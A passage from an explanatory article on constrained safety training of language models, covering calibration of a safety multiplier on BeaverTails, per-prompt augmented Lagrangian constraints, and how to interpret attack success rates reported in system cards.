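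On the held-out test set of BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels, the calibrated values met the limit for two models with 3 billion weights and one with 8 billion. For the two smaller models, values below the calibrated ones violated the limit, and values above them reduced helpfulness. The test prompts came from the same collection used to train the cost model, so these results are good evidence that calibration works on familiar prompts, but they provide no evidence about attacks.

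A separate, larger cost model rated the responses as much less harmful with the calibrated $\lambda$ than with $\lambda=0$, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini barely distinguishing helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73. They may be right, but another possible explanation is that the constraint mainly improved what cost models measure.

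Their finite-sample theorem is too loose to show how many responses calibration needs. With rewards and costs between $-1$ and 1, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda$ at most 2, getting one term of the error bound below 0.1 would take about 670 billion responses per prompt. They also warn that calibration may fail if deployment prompts differ from the calibration prompts. They suggest resampling the calibration set many times and using one of the higher values of $\lambda$. This accounts for chance variation in the prompts, but not for kinds of prompt that the set doesn't contain.

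### A limit for every prompt

As in everywhere learning, the pointwise constraints in *Every Sample Counts* give each training prompt its own dual variable. To cope with the non-convex losses of language models, Hounie and colleagues use an augmented Lagrangian, which replaces the usual constraint term for each example with

$$\alpha\Big(\ell-\varepsilon+\frac{\lambda}{2\alpha}\Big)_+^2-\frac{\lambda^2}{4\alpha}$$

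where $\ell$ is the constraint loss, $\varepsilon$ the constraint level, and $(\cdot)_+$ sets negative values to zero.

The squared term helps with the cosine problem from the first section (minimise $\cos x$ with $\sin x$ at most 0.5), where the ordinary Lagrangian was always lowest at one end of the range. With $\alpha=3$ and $\lambda=0.577$, the augmented version is lowest at the correct solution, $x=\pi/6$, where it equals 0.866, compared with 0.97 at $x=0$ and 1.04 at $x=\pi/2$. With $\alpha=1$ it would still be lowest at $\pi/2$, so $\alpha$ has to be large enough. Nobody knows the required size for a language model in advance, but performance in the experiments was not very sensitive to $\alpha$.

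They tested the method on small language models for safe instruction following, choosing when to call a software tool, and ranking search results. It reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance. The method can also relax the limit for individual prompts, with a quadratic penalty, as in resilient learning. For harmful requests, this loosens the limit most where refusal is hardest for the model.

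### Robustness figures in system cards

Developers often release a major new model with a system card that describes the model's abilities and the safety tests they ran. These cards commonly report resistance to adversarial inputs as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a prohibited response or action. This rate estimates the expected loss over the prompts in the test, with the finished model and its safeguards held fixed.

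Such a figure is a test result, even if the developer used adversarial training. It would reflect a training constraint only if the developer had set a limit beforehand and adjusted training in response to measured violations. A developer can also make a limit a condition for release, as in the held-out safety test, without using it in training.

To interpret the rate, a reader needs to know who chose the prompts, whether they could adapt the prompts to this model, and whether the rate counts single attempts or series of attempts. Even a rate of zero gives no bound on the success of an attacker who works on the model after its release.
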